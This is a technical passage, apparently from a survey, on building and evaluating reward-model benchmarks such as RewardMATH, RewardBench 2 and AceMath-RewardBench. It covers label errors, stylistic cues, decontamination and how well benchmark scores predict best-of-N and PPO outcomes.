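| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.8 | 68.9 | 20.1 | 39.4 |
| Beaver-7b-v2.0-reward | 60.4 | 48.0 | 7.2 | 29.6 |
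| Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b | 95.1 | 50.6 | 7.0 | 26.2 |
| GRM-Gemma-2B | 66.9 | 42.8 | 5.0 | 29.6 |
| *One score per step* | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 66.4 | 88.9 | 59.4 | 52.8 |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B | 79.9 | 86.1 | 55.1 | 56.2 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 81.4 | 48.2 | 15.7 | 37.4 |

The nine reward models that give a whole solution one score range from 5.0 to 37.3% against nine wrong solutions. The five process reward models, which score each step, range from 15.7 to 59.4%. Their results depend partly on how one combines the step scores. Multiplying them penalizes long solutions. Ten steps with a score of 0.95 each give 0.60, while five such steps give 0.77. In the 2025 paper, Kim and colleagues used the geometric mean, which is 0.95 in both cases. Among the process reward models, only those from Qwen and Skywork stand out. The other three score between 15.7 and 20.3%, about the same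 as ArmoRM or Skywork's single-score model.

Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b, the small OpenAssistant model from the previous section, lost its lead of almost 35 points over Beaver-7b-v2.0-reward. It got 34 problems right and Beaver got 35, so the two are better described as tied. Both were also below the 10% that random scores would give. Internlm2-7b-reward, which had practically the same RewardBench score as the OpenAssistant model, got more than five times as many problems right. It had the highest score in the 2024 results, and Kim and colleagues took this as a sign of real robustness in mathematics. The Qwen and Skywork process reward models have since scored much higher.

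Generative judges, language models that write out a grade, did even worse. Most scored close to zero on RewardMATH, and only the GPT-4 family did better. GPT-4 and Prometheus-2-7B, an open model for grading, had both looked like usable reward models on RewardBench. Kim and colleagues had each judge grade the solutions one at a time and found that most judges gave every solution the same grade.

The correct solution must score higher than every other, so a tie with any wrong solution counts as a failure. A judge that gives all ten solutions the same grade gets 0% under this rule, but would get 10% if a random draw broke the ties. The low scores therefore mean that these judges' grades are too coarse to pick out the correct solution, not that the judges prefer wrong ones. Ten solutions graded on a five-point scale must include ties, and a correct solution with full marks fails if any wrong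 solution also gets full marks. The rule is harsh, but a developer who used these grades for best-of-N sampling would face the same ties.

### The spread of errors in real models

The matched pairs allow the 95% example to be checked against real reward models. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B wins 88.9% of its matched pairs. If its losses were independent, it would beat all nine wrong solutions on 35% of problems. If scores were normally distributed, it would do so on 59%, and the published result is 59.4%. The same two predictions are 26% and 52% for Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, which scored 55.1%, and 8% and 33% for Internlm2-7b-reward, which scored 37.3%.

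In all three cases, losses cluster on certain problems about as much as the normal model predicts, or slightly more. Losses for Skywork's single-score model cluster less than the normal model predicts. It scores 20.1%, compared with a predicted 25%, but independent losses would give less than 4%. These comparisons are approximate because the single wrong solutions and the sets of nine are separate draws from the pool.

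Two of the models resemble the 95% example, but at lower accuracy. Math-Shepherd-7B gets 48.2% of matched pairs right and Beaver 48.0%, so neither looks better than chance on pairs. Yet Math-Shepherd ranks the correct solution first on 15.7% of problems and Beaver on only 7.2%. Math-Shepherd seems to judge some problems well and others very badly, while Beaver's scores look close to random throughout. In best-of-64 sampling, the policy got 37.4% of problems right with Math-Shepherd and 29.6% with Beaver. With Llama 3 8B as the policy, the gap was larger, at 40.2% against 27.6%. Here, how the errors were spread across problems mattered in use, and accuracy on pairs alone did not show this difference.

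A difference in one-to-many scores does not always lead to a difference in best-of-64 results. GRM-llama3-8B and Skywork's single-score model both rank the correct solution higher in 68.9% of matched pairs, but GRM-llama3-8B scores four points higher when the correct solution is compared with nine wrong ones. Their best-of-64 results are nearly equal, at 39.6% and 39.4%. With 483 problems, a score of about 20% has a standard error of almost two points, so the four-point gap may be partly due to chance.

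### Agreement with the results of using the models

RewardMATH's main claimed improvement is that its scores predict the results developers get when they use the reward models. The usual measure is $r^2$, the squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in those results that a straight-line fit to the benchmark scores explains. For best-of-N sampling, Kim and colleagues reported an $r^2$ above 0.8 for RewardMATH and below 0.13 for RewardBench's mathematics subset. They described the second figure as "almost no correlation".

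The 2025 data support this. Across the 14 reward models, the one-against-nine score and the best-of-64 result on MATH500 have a calculated $r^2$ of 0.94, compared with 0.03 for RewardBench's pairs. The 0.94 may be inflated because the benchmark and the best-of-64 test use the same problems. But the 2025 paper also reports best-of-64 results on 390 problems from the Chinese college entrance exam, where the values are 0.83 and 0.05, so most of the agreement carries over to new problems.

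Reinforcement learning gives weaker evidence. The paper reports PPO results for ten of the reward models with the MetaMATH policy, and the corresponding $r^2$ values are 0.67 and less than 0.01. However, the ten trained policies all solved between 26.0% and 30.2% of MATH500, a range of 21 problems. Each percentage has a standard error of about two points, so much of the policies' ranking could be due to chance.

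### Was it the number of answers or their style?

These correlations don't show whether RewardMATH predicts results better because of the style of its solutions or because of the number of wrong ones. Kim and colleagues examined this in 2024 by combining the correct and incorrect solutions of the two benchmarks in different ways. They concluded that similar-looking solutions and one-to-many comparisons both matter, but that conclusion doesn't establish how much each contributes.

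The per-model scores that Kim and colleagues published in 2025 allow a rough estimate. The table gives the $r^2$ between each version of the test and the best-of-64 results on MATH500, across the same 14 reward models. "Early GPT-4" is the GPT-4 without RLHF that generated RewardBench's wrong solutions.

| Correct solution | Wrong solutions | $r^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | One, from early GPT-4 (RewardBench) | 0.03 |
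| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from early GPT-4 | 0.18 |
| Human-written | One, from the mixed pool | 0.26 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from the mixed pool | 0.83 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from the mixed pool | 0.94 |

Most of the improvement comes from changing the solutions. With a single wrong solution per problem, $r^2$ rises from 0.03 to 0.83 when both the right and wrong solutions are changed. Changing only one of them helps little, because right and wrong solutions still look different. The human solutions average 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so a human solution is easy to recognize next to a wrong solution from any of the models. Early GPT-4's solutions are so long that they stand out even next to GPT-4o's.

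The remaining cue has a large effect on the OpenAssistant model. It scores the correct solution higher in 95.1% of the original pairs, but in only 20.2% when GPT-4o rewrites the correct solutions and the wrong ones stay the same. The mathematics has not changed, so the model's scores must have depended on how the solutions were written. The 2025 paper suggests a bias toward short solutions. For GRM-Gemma-2B, the same change raises accuracy from 66.9% to 98.4%, so a benchmark with only the correct solutions rewritten would have made it look nearly perfect. Its accuracy drops to 42.8% on matched pairs.

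This also explains most of the OpenAssistant model's collapse on RewardMATH. The model picks the correct solution in 50.6% of matched pairs, about the same as guessing. Against nine wrong solutions, guessing would score about 10%, and the model scores 7.0%. Its apparent skill disappeared because of the change in style, and the rest of the drop comes mostly from the new format's lower chance level.

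Using nine wrong solutions instead of one raises $r^2$ from 0.83 to 0.94. Without the two strongest process reward models, it still rises, from 0.70 to 0.88. But both samples are small, with 14 and 12 reward models, and several of the models come from the same developers. With 14 models, a 95% confidence interval for an $r^2$ of 0.83 runs from about 0.55 to 0.95, so the true gain could be smaller or larger than measured.

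The table also can't separate the effect of the strict rule from the effect of the extra data. Using nine wrong solutions makes the result depend less on which one happens to be drawn, and an average over nine pairs would have the same benefit. No version in the 2025 paper compared nine wrong solutions with a human-written correct one, so the effect of the number alone, without the change in style, is unknown. More wrong answers alone do not seem to be enough, since a version with three restyled copies of the same wrong solution had an $r^2$ of only 0.24. The discussion of the choice of score covers how much additional answers help when the total number is fixed.

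Based on these figures, matching the style of wrong answers to the correct one matters more than adding more wrong answers. If nine wrong answers all differ visibly from the correct one, the benchmark would mostly measure that visible difference nine times. A single wrong answer in the same style as the correct one already predicts best-of-N results fairly well, and adding others from different models probably improves the prediction.

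### Is the rule too strict?

Kim and colleagues call it "fairly strict" to count only first place. A reward model that ranks the correct solution second on every problem is clearly better than one that always ranks it last, but both get 0%. For this reason, they also report mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which gives the two models 0.50 and 0.10.

In practice, giving partial credit with MRR seems to predict best-of-64 results as well as the strict rule does, at least for these 14 models. The 2025 paper has a second column of results for the one-against-nine format, which it describes as the average over all pairs, but the values fit MRR much better. The OpenAssistant model, for example, has 27.0 in that column, near the 29 that random scores would give as MRR (in percent) and far from the 50 expected for pairs. If the column does contain MRR, its $r^2$ with the best-of-64 results is 0.94, the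 same as for the strict rule.

The strict rule matches what best-of-N sampling requires when only one of the sampled answers is correct. If a policy solves a given problem one time in ten, about 39% of its sets of ten samples contain exactly one correct solution. If it solves the problem half the time, about 1% do. There are then usually several correct solutions, and the reward model only needs to rank one of them first. RewardMATH's items therefore resemble problems that a policy finds hard, and its percentages do not predict how often best-of-N sampling will succeed. Internlm2-7b-reward scored 37.3% on the benchmark, but the policy solved 46.0% of problems when this model chose among its answers. Beaver scored 7.2%, and the policy solved 29.6% with it.

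### Evidence from one subject

The RewardMATH results cover only mathematics. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call extending the work to other tasks a crucial next step. The same group's 2025 study made a first attempt with code and safety, using several correct and several incorrect answers.

A high score may also reflect skill at solving problems, which is narrower than skill at judging answers. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) tested eight open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families as evaluators on RewardMATH and found a correlation of 0.83 between their scores and their own ability to solve MATH problems. With only eight models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.97. For these models, the benchmark partly measures mathematical ability, which a mathematical reward model can reasonably be expected to need, and the paper concludes that a strong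 solver can serve as a reward model without further training. However, the correlation gives little reason to expect the same ranking on tasks such as giving advice or writing fiction, where a model can't solve the problem first and then compare final answers.

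## Collecting and labelling the candidate answers

In the RewardMATH results, the style of the answers mattered more than their number. Style depends on where a benchmark's builders get the prompts, which models answer them, and how the builders decide that an answer is wrong. RewardBench 2 is a good example because its builders describe most of these choices. Malik and colleagues released it in June 2025 and published the paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains, with answers from 20 language models and a few from people. In five domains, each prompt comes with one chosen and three rejected answers.

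### Finding prompts and removing overlap

About 70% of the prompts are questions that real people typed into a chatbot. Malik and colleagues took them from unreleased conversations in WildChat, a project that collects chatbot logs with users' consent. They annotated the prompts with one automatic tool, sorted them by topic with another, and then inspected the results by hand. Further checks cut an initial set of about 3,000 prompts to 1,865. The safety prompts come from CoCoNot, an existing dataset of requests that a model should not simply fulfil. The researchers wrote the prompts for the sixth domain, Ties, with help from AI models.

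Most earlier benchmarks reuse prompts from public tests of language models, which makes their validity hard to check. Suppose a reward model has seen the MATH problems and their answers in training. It will do well both on a benchmark made of MATH problems and when a developer uses it to pick answers to them. The two results will then correlate across many reward models, even if neither predicts performance on new problems. Decontamination guards against this by removing prompts that overlap with public tests. Malik and colleagues compared their prompts with 20 widely used evaluations and made sure none overlapped.

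*AceMath* describes one such procedure for cleaning training data. The procedure strips punctuation, then drops a training problem if it shares a run of 13 words with a test problem and their longest common subsequence exceeds 60% of its length. (A common subsequence is a series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.) The second condition keeps problems that share only a stock phrase. A rule like this catches copies but can miss reworded or translated problems. It also can't remove any problem shorter than 13 words, such as "What is 17 times 6?"

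Decontamination also protects only against overlap that exists when the builders run it. Once a benchmark is public, its prompts and labels can end up in the training data of later reward models.

### Getting answers from many models

Reward models tend to favor text from the language model they were built on. To measure this, Malik and colleagues collected answers from eight language models to 977 prompts and had reward models rank them. The answers differed in quality, so the researchers compared how different reward models ranked the same answers. Reward models built on Tulu, an open model family, ranked Tulu's answers higher than reward models built on Llama or Qwen did. The same pattern held for Llama and Qwen. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it persisted when the researchers separated the reward models by training data. If Llama models had written most of the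 chosen answers, the benchmark would have given Llama-based reward models an advantage.

The pool of models differs by domain. Precise instruction following is difficult, so its answers come from five strong models. Three of the eight models for mathematics specialize in it. The safety answers come from twelve models, some of them weak or deliberately permissive, because most recent models refused the harmful requests and so gave no wrong answers. The newest models date from late 2024, so mistakes typical of later models may be missing.

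### Labeling the answers

Each domain has its own method for deciding which answers are wrong. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for labels that these methods got wrong. Land had also worked on RewardBench 2. They had 114 models judge items from seven benchmarks, including most of RewardBench 2 except Ties. Item response theory is a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test takers and the properties of the questions together. In the version that Land and Bikel used, a model with ability $\theta$ agrees with an item's label with probability

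$$P = c + (d - c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape, $b$ is the item's difficulty, and $a$ sets how steep the curve is. The weakest models agree with the label at a rate near $c$ and the strongest at a rate near $d$. Agreement should rise with ability, with $d$ close to 1, if the label is right, and fall with ability if it is wrong. Land and Bikel fitted every item with both $d = 1$ and $d = 0$, and flagged the items that the second curve fitted better.

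They flagged 874 of 19,164 items. The referee, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, classified 81% of the flagged items as mislabeled or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the others. The referee may share biases with the models whose disagreement produced the flags, so the flags identify items to review rather than proven errors. The last column of the table shows the share of flagged items in each domain of RewardBench 2.

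| Domain | Prompts | Where the wrong answers come from | How the builders checked them | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Natural mistakes, and models told to make subtle errors | Two language-model judges had to agree | 10% |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Answers that miss an added constraint | A program, then a manual check | 21% |
| Mathematics | 183 | Natural mistakes | Majority vote, then a manual check | 9% |
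| Safety | 450 | Models that comply, some after a jailbreak | GPT-4o with rubrics, then a manual check | 7% |
| Focus | 495 | Answers to an altered prompt | Manual check of the method only | 10% |
| Ties | 102 | Lists of wrong answers, made with AI help | Manual check | Not audited |

The final score is the plain average of the six domain scores, so one Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as one Focus prompt.

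**Factuality.** GPT-4o sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate ones. After building sets of four, Malik and colleagues used a second model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to pick the most accurate answer in each set. They discarded the sets on which the two judges disagreed, about 30% of them. How much this helps depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose each judge is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no verdicts. If their errors are independent, 1.2% of the verdicts they agree on are wrong. If they always err together, 10% are still wrong, so the second judge doesn't help. The filter probably also removes many hard cases, since judges disagree most often on those.

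A label based on accuracy alone can also leave out other qualities that matter, such as format. One prompt asks for ten flashcards on genetics. The rejected answer provides them but describes two well-known research tools incorrectly, while the chosen answer is more accurate but doesn't use the flashcard format. Every generative model on the audit's panel disagreed with the label, and Land and Bikel consider the item a matter of taste.

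**Precise instruction following.** Malik and colleagues added a constraint to each prompt, such as "Answer without the letter u", and used a program to check whether the answers obeyed it. All four answers to a prompt come from the same model. With different models, a good answer that breaks the constraint might be compared with a poor one that obeys it, and it isn't clear which should rank higher. For the same reason, they dropped the harshest constraints, such as one that makes each word start with the next letter of the alphabet.

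A program applies the rule literally. Land and Bikel found chosen answers that satisfied the wording of a constraint while a rejected answer came closer to its intent. This domain has the largest share of flagged items, but its flags may also be the least reliable, because a program will detect a stray "u" that strong language models miss, and the models are then wrong to disagree with the label. Land and Bikel acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a wrong label from a case where strong models converge on the same wrong choice.

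**Mathematics.** Each model in the pool wrote five answers to a problem, and the most common result became the reference answer. A small language model then graded all the answers against it. In one item, a triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The rejected answers call it obtuse, and one gives as its reason that 80° is greater than 90°. A majority vote works well on a problem like this, but it fails when many models make the same mistake. If 24 of 40 answers reach the same wrong result and only 10 are right, the wrong result becomes the reference answer and the correct answers end up among the rejected ones.

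Malik and colleagues therefore checked every mathematics item by hand, but some errors seem to remain. In one item, where the task is to solve a formula for a variable, the chosen solution confuses lowercase *c* with capital *C*, and a rejected solution handles both correctly.

Benchmarks that use published reference answers don't need a vote, but they inherit any mistakes in the source. Land and Bikel traced one such error through three datasets. The problem asks how far a hawk's dropped prey travels along its curved path, and the correct answer is 209.1 meters. When the problem was adapted for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, 198.7 was marked as correct. JudgeBench, a benchmark for language models as judges, reused that answer key and so labeled a wrong answer as chosen. Comparing answers with the reference can also introduce errors. *AceMath* reports that automatic checkers sometimes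 reject a correct answer because of its format, since the same number can be written as 1/2, 0.5 or a LaTeX fraction.

**Safety.** GPT-4o graded the answers using rubrics, written criteria for each type of request. Malik and colleagues left out types where people disagree about the right behavior, such as subjective questions. Each item compares one answer that does not comply, such as a refusal to explain how to build a homemade tattoo gun, with three that do, so a reward model that always prefers the more cautious answer should score very well. The first RewardBench limited this problem by including harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

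The rubrics can also be too strict. In one item, a user asks for a script for a *Game of Thrones* episode. The chosen answer refuses on copyright grounds, while a rejected one outlines harmless fan fiction. It is unclear how much of this domain people checked, because Malik and colleagues say they verified every example but Land and Bikel say roughly half were checked.

**Focus.** The builders had a language model alter the prompt slightly, then collected answers to the altered versions to use as off-topic answers. For a question about the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, the rejected answers discuss its effects on diplomacy, the environment and public opinion. This takes little work, and Malik and colleagues checked the method rather than each item. The method fails when an answer to the altered question also answers the original.

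The method comes from LLMBar, which supplied trick pairs for the first RewardBench. Land and Bikel found a clear failure among those pairs. A user asks why 3D prints keep coming loose from the printing surface. The rejected answer, apparently written for a question about warping, gives five remedies that would help. The chosen answer offers advice such as using a smooth surface.

### Matching chosen and rejected answers

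Correct labels are of little use if a surface cue reveals them, as in the mathematics pairs of the first RewardBench. Taking all the answers to a prompt from one model removes many such cues. In Factuality, Malik and colleagues compared this with taking answers from different models. They found no clear difference in difficulty, and reward models' scores on the different versions correlated above 0.85. Mixing several language models therefore seems much less harmful than mixing human and machine solutions, which had a large effect in the RewardMATH data.

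*Personalized RewardBench* also pairs answers of similar quality. Human annotators rated both answers in each pair highly for factuality, relevance and helpfulness, but only the chosen one meets the particular user's needs. Recognizing generally good answers therefore doesn't help a reward model that ignores what the user wants.

Rewriting answers to control their length can change which one is better. The hard chat pairs in RM-Bench combine a very short version of the good answer with a long version of the flawed one, to test whether reward models favor style over substance. Land and Bikel flagged 32% of these pairs. In one of them, the user asks for a program that finds the elements two arrays have in common. The shortened chosen answer only restates the task, while the rejected answer contains working code. The label was probably right for the original answers, but it needs to be checked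 again after the chosen answer is shortened.

A builder can look for leftover cues by applying rules that ignore the content, such as "pick the shortest answer". With one chosen and three rejected answers, a rule like this should be right about 25% of the time. A much higher or lower figure means that length is correlated with the label.

### Prompts with several right answers

"Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers. If a benchmark labels "red" as chosen and includes "green" among the rejected answers, a perfect judge would not favor red over green, so it would fail the item half the time. With three correct colors among the rejected answers, it would fail three times out of four. Using only wrong colors as rejected answers corrects the labels, but a single chosen answer still leaves the other six correct answers untested. A reward model could pass the item by ranking red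 first, even if it ranked violet below brown.

Ties gives the reward model all the correct answers together with several wrong ones. The score has two parts. For the first, every correct answer must score higher than every wrong one. For the second, the gap between correct and wrong answers must be larger than the gap between the best-scored and worst-scored correct answers. Here are three imaginary reward models, with the gap between the two groups measured from the lowest correct score to the highest wrong one:

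| | Highest correct | Lowest correct | Highest wrong | All correct above all wrong? | Gap to wrong answers | Spread among correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3.1 (red) | 2.4 (violet) | 1.2 (brown) | Yes | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Model B | 5.0 (red) | 2.4 (violet) | 1.2 (brown) | Yes | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Model C | 3.1 (red) | 1.0 (violet) | 1.2 (brown) | No | −0.2 | 2.1 |

Model A passes both parts, Model B passes only the first, and Model C passes neither. Best-of-N sampling would return "red" with all three. But in reinforcement learning, Model B would reward a policy more for switching from violet to red than for switching from brown to violet, so the policy would have a stronger incentive to say "red" every time than to stop giving wrong answers. Malik and colleagues added the second part for this reason. They combine the two parts in a weighted score but do not state the weights in the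 paper.

The first part is demanding: with seven correct answers and three wrong ones, random scores would rank every correct answer above every wrong one only once in 120 attempts on average. It also requires a complete and undisputed list of correct answers. Some descriptions of the rainbow include cyan, so a builder who lists "cyan" as wrong will penalize reward models that reasonably score it highly.

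### How label errors grow with the format

A benchmark with more rejected answers per prompt has more places for a label to be wrong. Suppose a share $e$ of the "rejected" answers is in fact acceptable and these errors are independent. An item with $k$ rejected answers is sound only if all of them are really wrong, so the share of faulty items is

$$1 - (1 - e)^k$$

For an error rate of 2%, this gives:

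| Format | Faulty items | Expected score of a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| One against one | 2% | 99% |
| One against three | 6% | 97% |
| One against nine | 17% | 91% |

The last column assumes that a perfect judge picks at random between equally good answers. A reward model that scores 91% on a one-against-nine benchmark may therefore have no real errors left to fix, even though it could score 99% if the same labels were used in pairs.

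A wrong chosen answer also makes an item faulty, but unlike errors in rejected answers, this does not become more likely as the item gains rejected answers. Errors can also cluster within an item, as when the reference answer to a mathematics problem is wrong and several correct solutions are labelled as rejected. Fewer items are then faulty than the formula predicts.

An error rate of 2% is realistic. In the first round, reviewers of *Personalized RewardBench* objected to 71 of its 2,830 rejected answers, or 2.5%, and to 92 chosen ones. If all 71 had been mislabeled, a one-against-nine benchmark built from answers of this quality would have had faults in a fifth of its items. The true rate of mislabeling was probably lower, because the objections covered several aspects of quality. A second round is worth the effort, since reviewers objected to only 5 rejected and 23 chosen answers after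 the first corrections. In RewardBench 2, an error rate of 3.5% per rejected answer would be enough to produce the share of items that the audit flagged, about 10%.

Wrong labels can also change the ranking. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which leads the results in the RewardBench 2 paper, agreed with 78% of the likely wrong labels on preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for its peers. If that difference holds within RewardBench 2, it could add up to four points to the model's final score, which is more than its two-point lead over second place. Land and Bikel suggest that test items may have entered its training data by accident, or that its developers may have tuned it towards such benchmarks. They can't tell which, because Skywork has not released the data.

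### Natural mistakes and planted ones

A benchmark builder can collect mistakes that models make naturally or prompt models to make them on purpose. For Factuality, Malik and colleagues tried both kinds of rejected answer and a mixture of the two. Reward models did worst on the natural mistakes, which suggests that deliberate errors are easier to recognize. In one implausible example from the benchmark, a rejected answer about how Test cricket differs from one-day cricket invents a "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes. A policy in training would probably make less obvious mistakes.

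Planted errors therefore tend to make reward models look more accurate than they would be on natural mistakes. Whether they also change the order of the models is a separate question, and the paper does not answer it. Since natural mistakes alone would have left too few items, the researchers combined 213 items of the natural kind with 269 of the planted kind. (These add up to 482, seven more than the domain's stated total.)

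Scores in the other domains fit the same pattern. Prompting produced many or all of the wrong answers in Safety and Focus, while all the mistakes in mathematics and precise instruction following are natural. Of the 21 top models in the RewardBench 2 paper, 19 score higher on both Safety and Focus than on either mathematics or precise instruction following. This is only weak evidence, because the domains also differ in difficulty.

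Planted errors can be too small as well as too obvious. RM-Bench made its flawed chat answers by having a model insert factual errors. Land and Bikel found pairs in which the insertion had failed and both answers were equally good. In another pair, the planted error was to call opor ayam, an Indonesian chicken dish, a soup instead of a curry. The rejected recipe was otherwise complete and more authentic, while the chosen one broke off in the middle.

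### Drawing eight answers from sixty-four

AceMath-RewardBench, from 2024, uses only natural answers and does not sort them into chosen and rejected ones. Its problems come from seven mathematics and science datasets, and each has 64 answers, eight from each of eight language models. The benchmark draws 8 of the 64 at random, checks whether the one the reward model scores highest is correct, and averages the results over 100 random seeds.

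The number of correct answers varies from draw to draw, as it does in real best-of-N sampling. If 8 of the 64 answers to a problem are correct, 32% of the draws contain no correct answer, 42% contain exactly one and 26% contain more than one. Even a perfect reward model cannot score 100%, because some draws contain no correct answer. The best possible average over the seven datasets is 77.2%, and majority voting, which picks the most common answer, scores 65.0%. AceMath-72B-RM, the same team's reward model, scored 69.5%. Internlm2-7b-reward, which had looked strong in the early RewardMATH results, scored 62.5%, less than majority voting.

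Label errors also affect scores less here than in a one-against-nine format, because only the label of the selected answer counts. If the answer checker wrongly rejects 2% of correct solutions, a reward model's score drops by at most about two points, unless the model tends to score answers higher when they use formats that the checker parses incorrectly.

Averaging over 100 seeds removes most of the luck in which answers are drawn, but it cannot make up for a limited number of problems. On the 500 problems from MATH, the three best reward models scored 86.72%, 86.64% and 86.63%, so the first and third differ by less than half a problem.

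The choice of answer models may also have helped some of the top-ranked reward models. Four of the eight answer models are Qwen mathematics models, and AceMath-72B-RM descends from one, as does Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B in second place. Reward models tend to favor text from their own family, so these two may have had an advantage on problems that only the Qwen models solved. According to *AceMath*, the training data for AceMath-72B-RM also included answers from at least four of the eight, and therefore examples of their style.

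## Deciding how many answers to use and which score to report

RewardBench gives each prompt two answers, RewardMATH gives it ten, and AceMath-RewardBench draws eight from a pool of 64. Extra answers reveal more about how a reward model handles a prompt, but generating and labeling them takes effort that could go into more prompts. One can compare these options by building several versions of the same test and checking which best predicts the results of optimization. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) did this in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, using reward models into which they had introduced flaws.

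### Ten reward models, each in turn the gold standard

Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct on about 105,000 preference pairs. For each model, they swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a different share of the pairs. The swaps overlapped, so models with 5% and 15% of the pairs swapped would have been trained on conflicting labels for 10% of the pairs.

Each of the ten models served in turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. The gold model also labeled the test answers, so accuracy here means how often the proxy and the gold model agree on which of two answers is better. The gold reward is known exactly, and the labels contain no errors.

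For every reward model, Wen and colleagues optimized a copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct in two ways. In best-of-N sampling they kept the best of 1,280 answers per prompt, and in PPO they set the KL penalty to zero. They measured the outcome with the normalized drop ratio (NDR):

$$\mathrm{NDR} = \frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is the average gold reward of a policy's answers, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, and the other two policies come from optimizing it against the proxy and against the gold reward with identical settings. If the starting policy averages 1.0, and optimizing against the gold reward raises this to 3.0 while optimizing against the proxy raises it to 2.5, the NDR is 1.5/2.0, or 0.75. Optimizing against the proxy therefore achieved three quarters of the possible gain, and the regret is the remaining quarter. Despite the name,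 a higher ratio is better, and a negative one means that optimizing against the proxy made the policy worse.

On RewardBench's own prompts and answers, accuracy had a Spearman correlation (a correlation between rankings) of 0.75 with the NDR under best-of-N and 0.61 under PPO. Wen and colleagues also ranked the nine policies, and the one obtained with the most accurate proxy had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO, compared with 0.31 for a proxy picked at random. Accuracy is therefore a useful guide, but proxies with similar accuracy often led to quite different regret.

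The PPO correlation of 0.61 is uncertain, because an appendix table lists 0.48 for the same reward models, also with a KL penalty of zero. Several of the effects described below are smaller than that difference.

The design also can't reveal errors common to all ten reward models, such as a preference for long answers. The models share a base model and most of their training labels, so a common error would never appear as a disagreement between proxy and gold. Reward models can also differ in ways other than flipped labels. In a further test, Wen and colleagues varied either the base model or the amount of training data. Accuracy predicted best-of-N results much less well when the models differed in the amount of data, possibly because those models were too similar.

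### From two answers to five

With two answers per prompt, a reward model gets the pair either right or wrong. Five answers form ten pairs, and their ranking can be scored in several ways. Suppose the gold rewards of answers A to E are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and a proxy ranks them B, A, C, E, D. The table shows this ranking's score on common measures, and how well each measure, averaged over all prompts, predicted the NDR.

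| Measure | Value in the example | Correlation, best-of-N | Correlation, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on one pair | 0 or 100% | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Accuracy on all ten pairs | 80% | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Kendall's τ (correct minus incorrect pairs, as a share of all pairs) | 0.6 | 0.665 | 0.686 |
| Spearman correlation of the ranks | 0.8 | 0.664 | 0.680 |
| ξ, a newer rank correlation | 0.25 (0.5 at most for five answers) | 0.677 | 0.688 |
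| Reciprocal of the top pick's gold rank | 0.5 | 0.650 | 0.675 |
| Top pick's gain over the average, as a share of the best possible gain | 0.5 | 0.666 | 0.670 |
| Calibration error | Depends on the proxy's scores | 0.173 | 0.063 |

Going from two answers to five raises accuracy's correlation with regret by only 0.02 under best-of-N and 0.03 under PPO. Wen and colleagues repeated the calculation with 64 random draws of answers to the same prompts, and the result for two answers varied by about 0.04 to 0.05 from draw to draw. Averaged over 64 draws, the gain is probably real for these ten models, but someone building a benchmark makes only one draw. If the reported spreads are standard deviations, a five-answer test would predict regret better than a two-answer test about seven times in ten.

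The clearer benefit is stability. With five answers, the spread falls below 0.02, so the benchmark's usefulness depends less on which answers its builders happened to collect.

The choice among ranking measures hardly matters. Without ties, Kendall's τ is twice the accuracy minus one, so both must rank reward models in the same order. Their correlations in the table still differ by about 0.01, which must come from rare ties or separate random draws. ξ leads Kendall's τ by no more than that difference under PPO and by only slightly more under best-of-N. Accuracy is the easiest of these measures to explain, and reporting it loses little information.

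Calibration error is the exception. It measures how far the preference probabilities implied by the score gaps are from the actual rates of agreement. It predicts little, which is unsurprising because multiplying all of a reward model's scores by ten changes these probabilities but not the order of the answers, so best-of-N sampling would return the same answers.

### More answers or more prompts

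The comparison above gives the five-answer test more than twice as many answers, so Wen and colleagues also compared tests with the same total number of answers. Tests with more answers per prompt generally predicted regret better than tests with more prompts, although the advantage shrank as the total grew. They found the same with Qwen 2.5 7B as the policy.

The number of pairs explains part of this. A thousand answers can form 500 pairs on 500 prompts, or 2,000 pairs on 200 prompts with five answers each. Many of the extra pairs share answers, but they still add information, and in this experiment the gold reward model labels them, so they need no human annotation.

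Because human annotation costs money, Wen and colleagues ran another version that measured the budget in pairwise comparisons. They simulated an annotator who sorts the answers by comparing two at a time and makes mistakes at the rate given by the Bradley-Terry model, with each gap in gold reward doubled. This annotator picks the better of two answers 73% of the time if their gold rewards differ by half a point, and 88% of the time if they differ by a full point.

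Under best-of-N, using more answers per prompt still helped with the same total budget, but when that budget was small, the benefit soon faded as the number of answers grew. Under PPO, using more answers had no significant advantage. Even the most efficient method can need seven comparisons to rank five answers. With 700 comparisons, one can therefore compare one pair of answers on each of 700 prompts, or fully rank five answers on each of about 100 prompts. The rankings yield about 1,000 pairs, about 43% more than the single pairs, but cover only about a seventh as many prompts.

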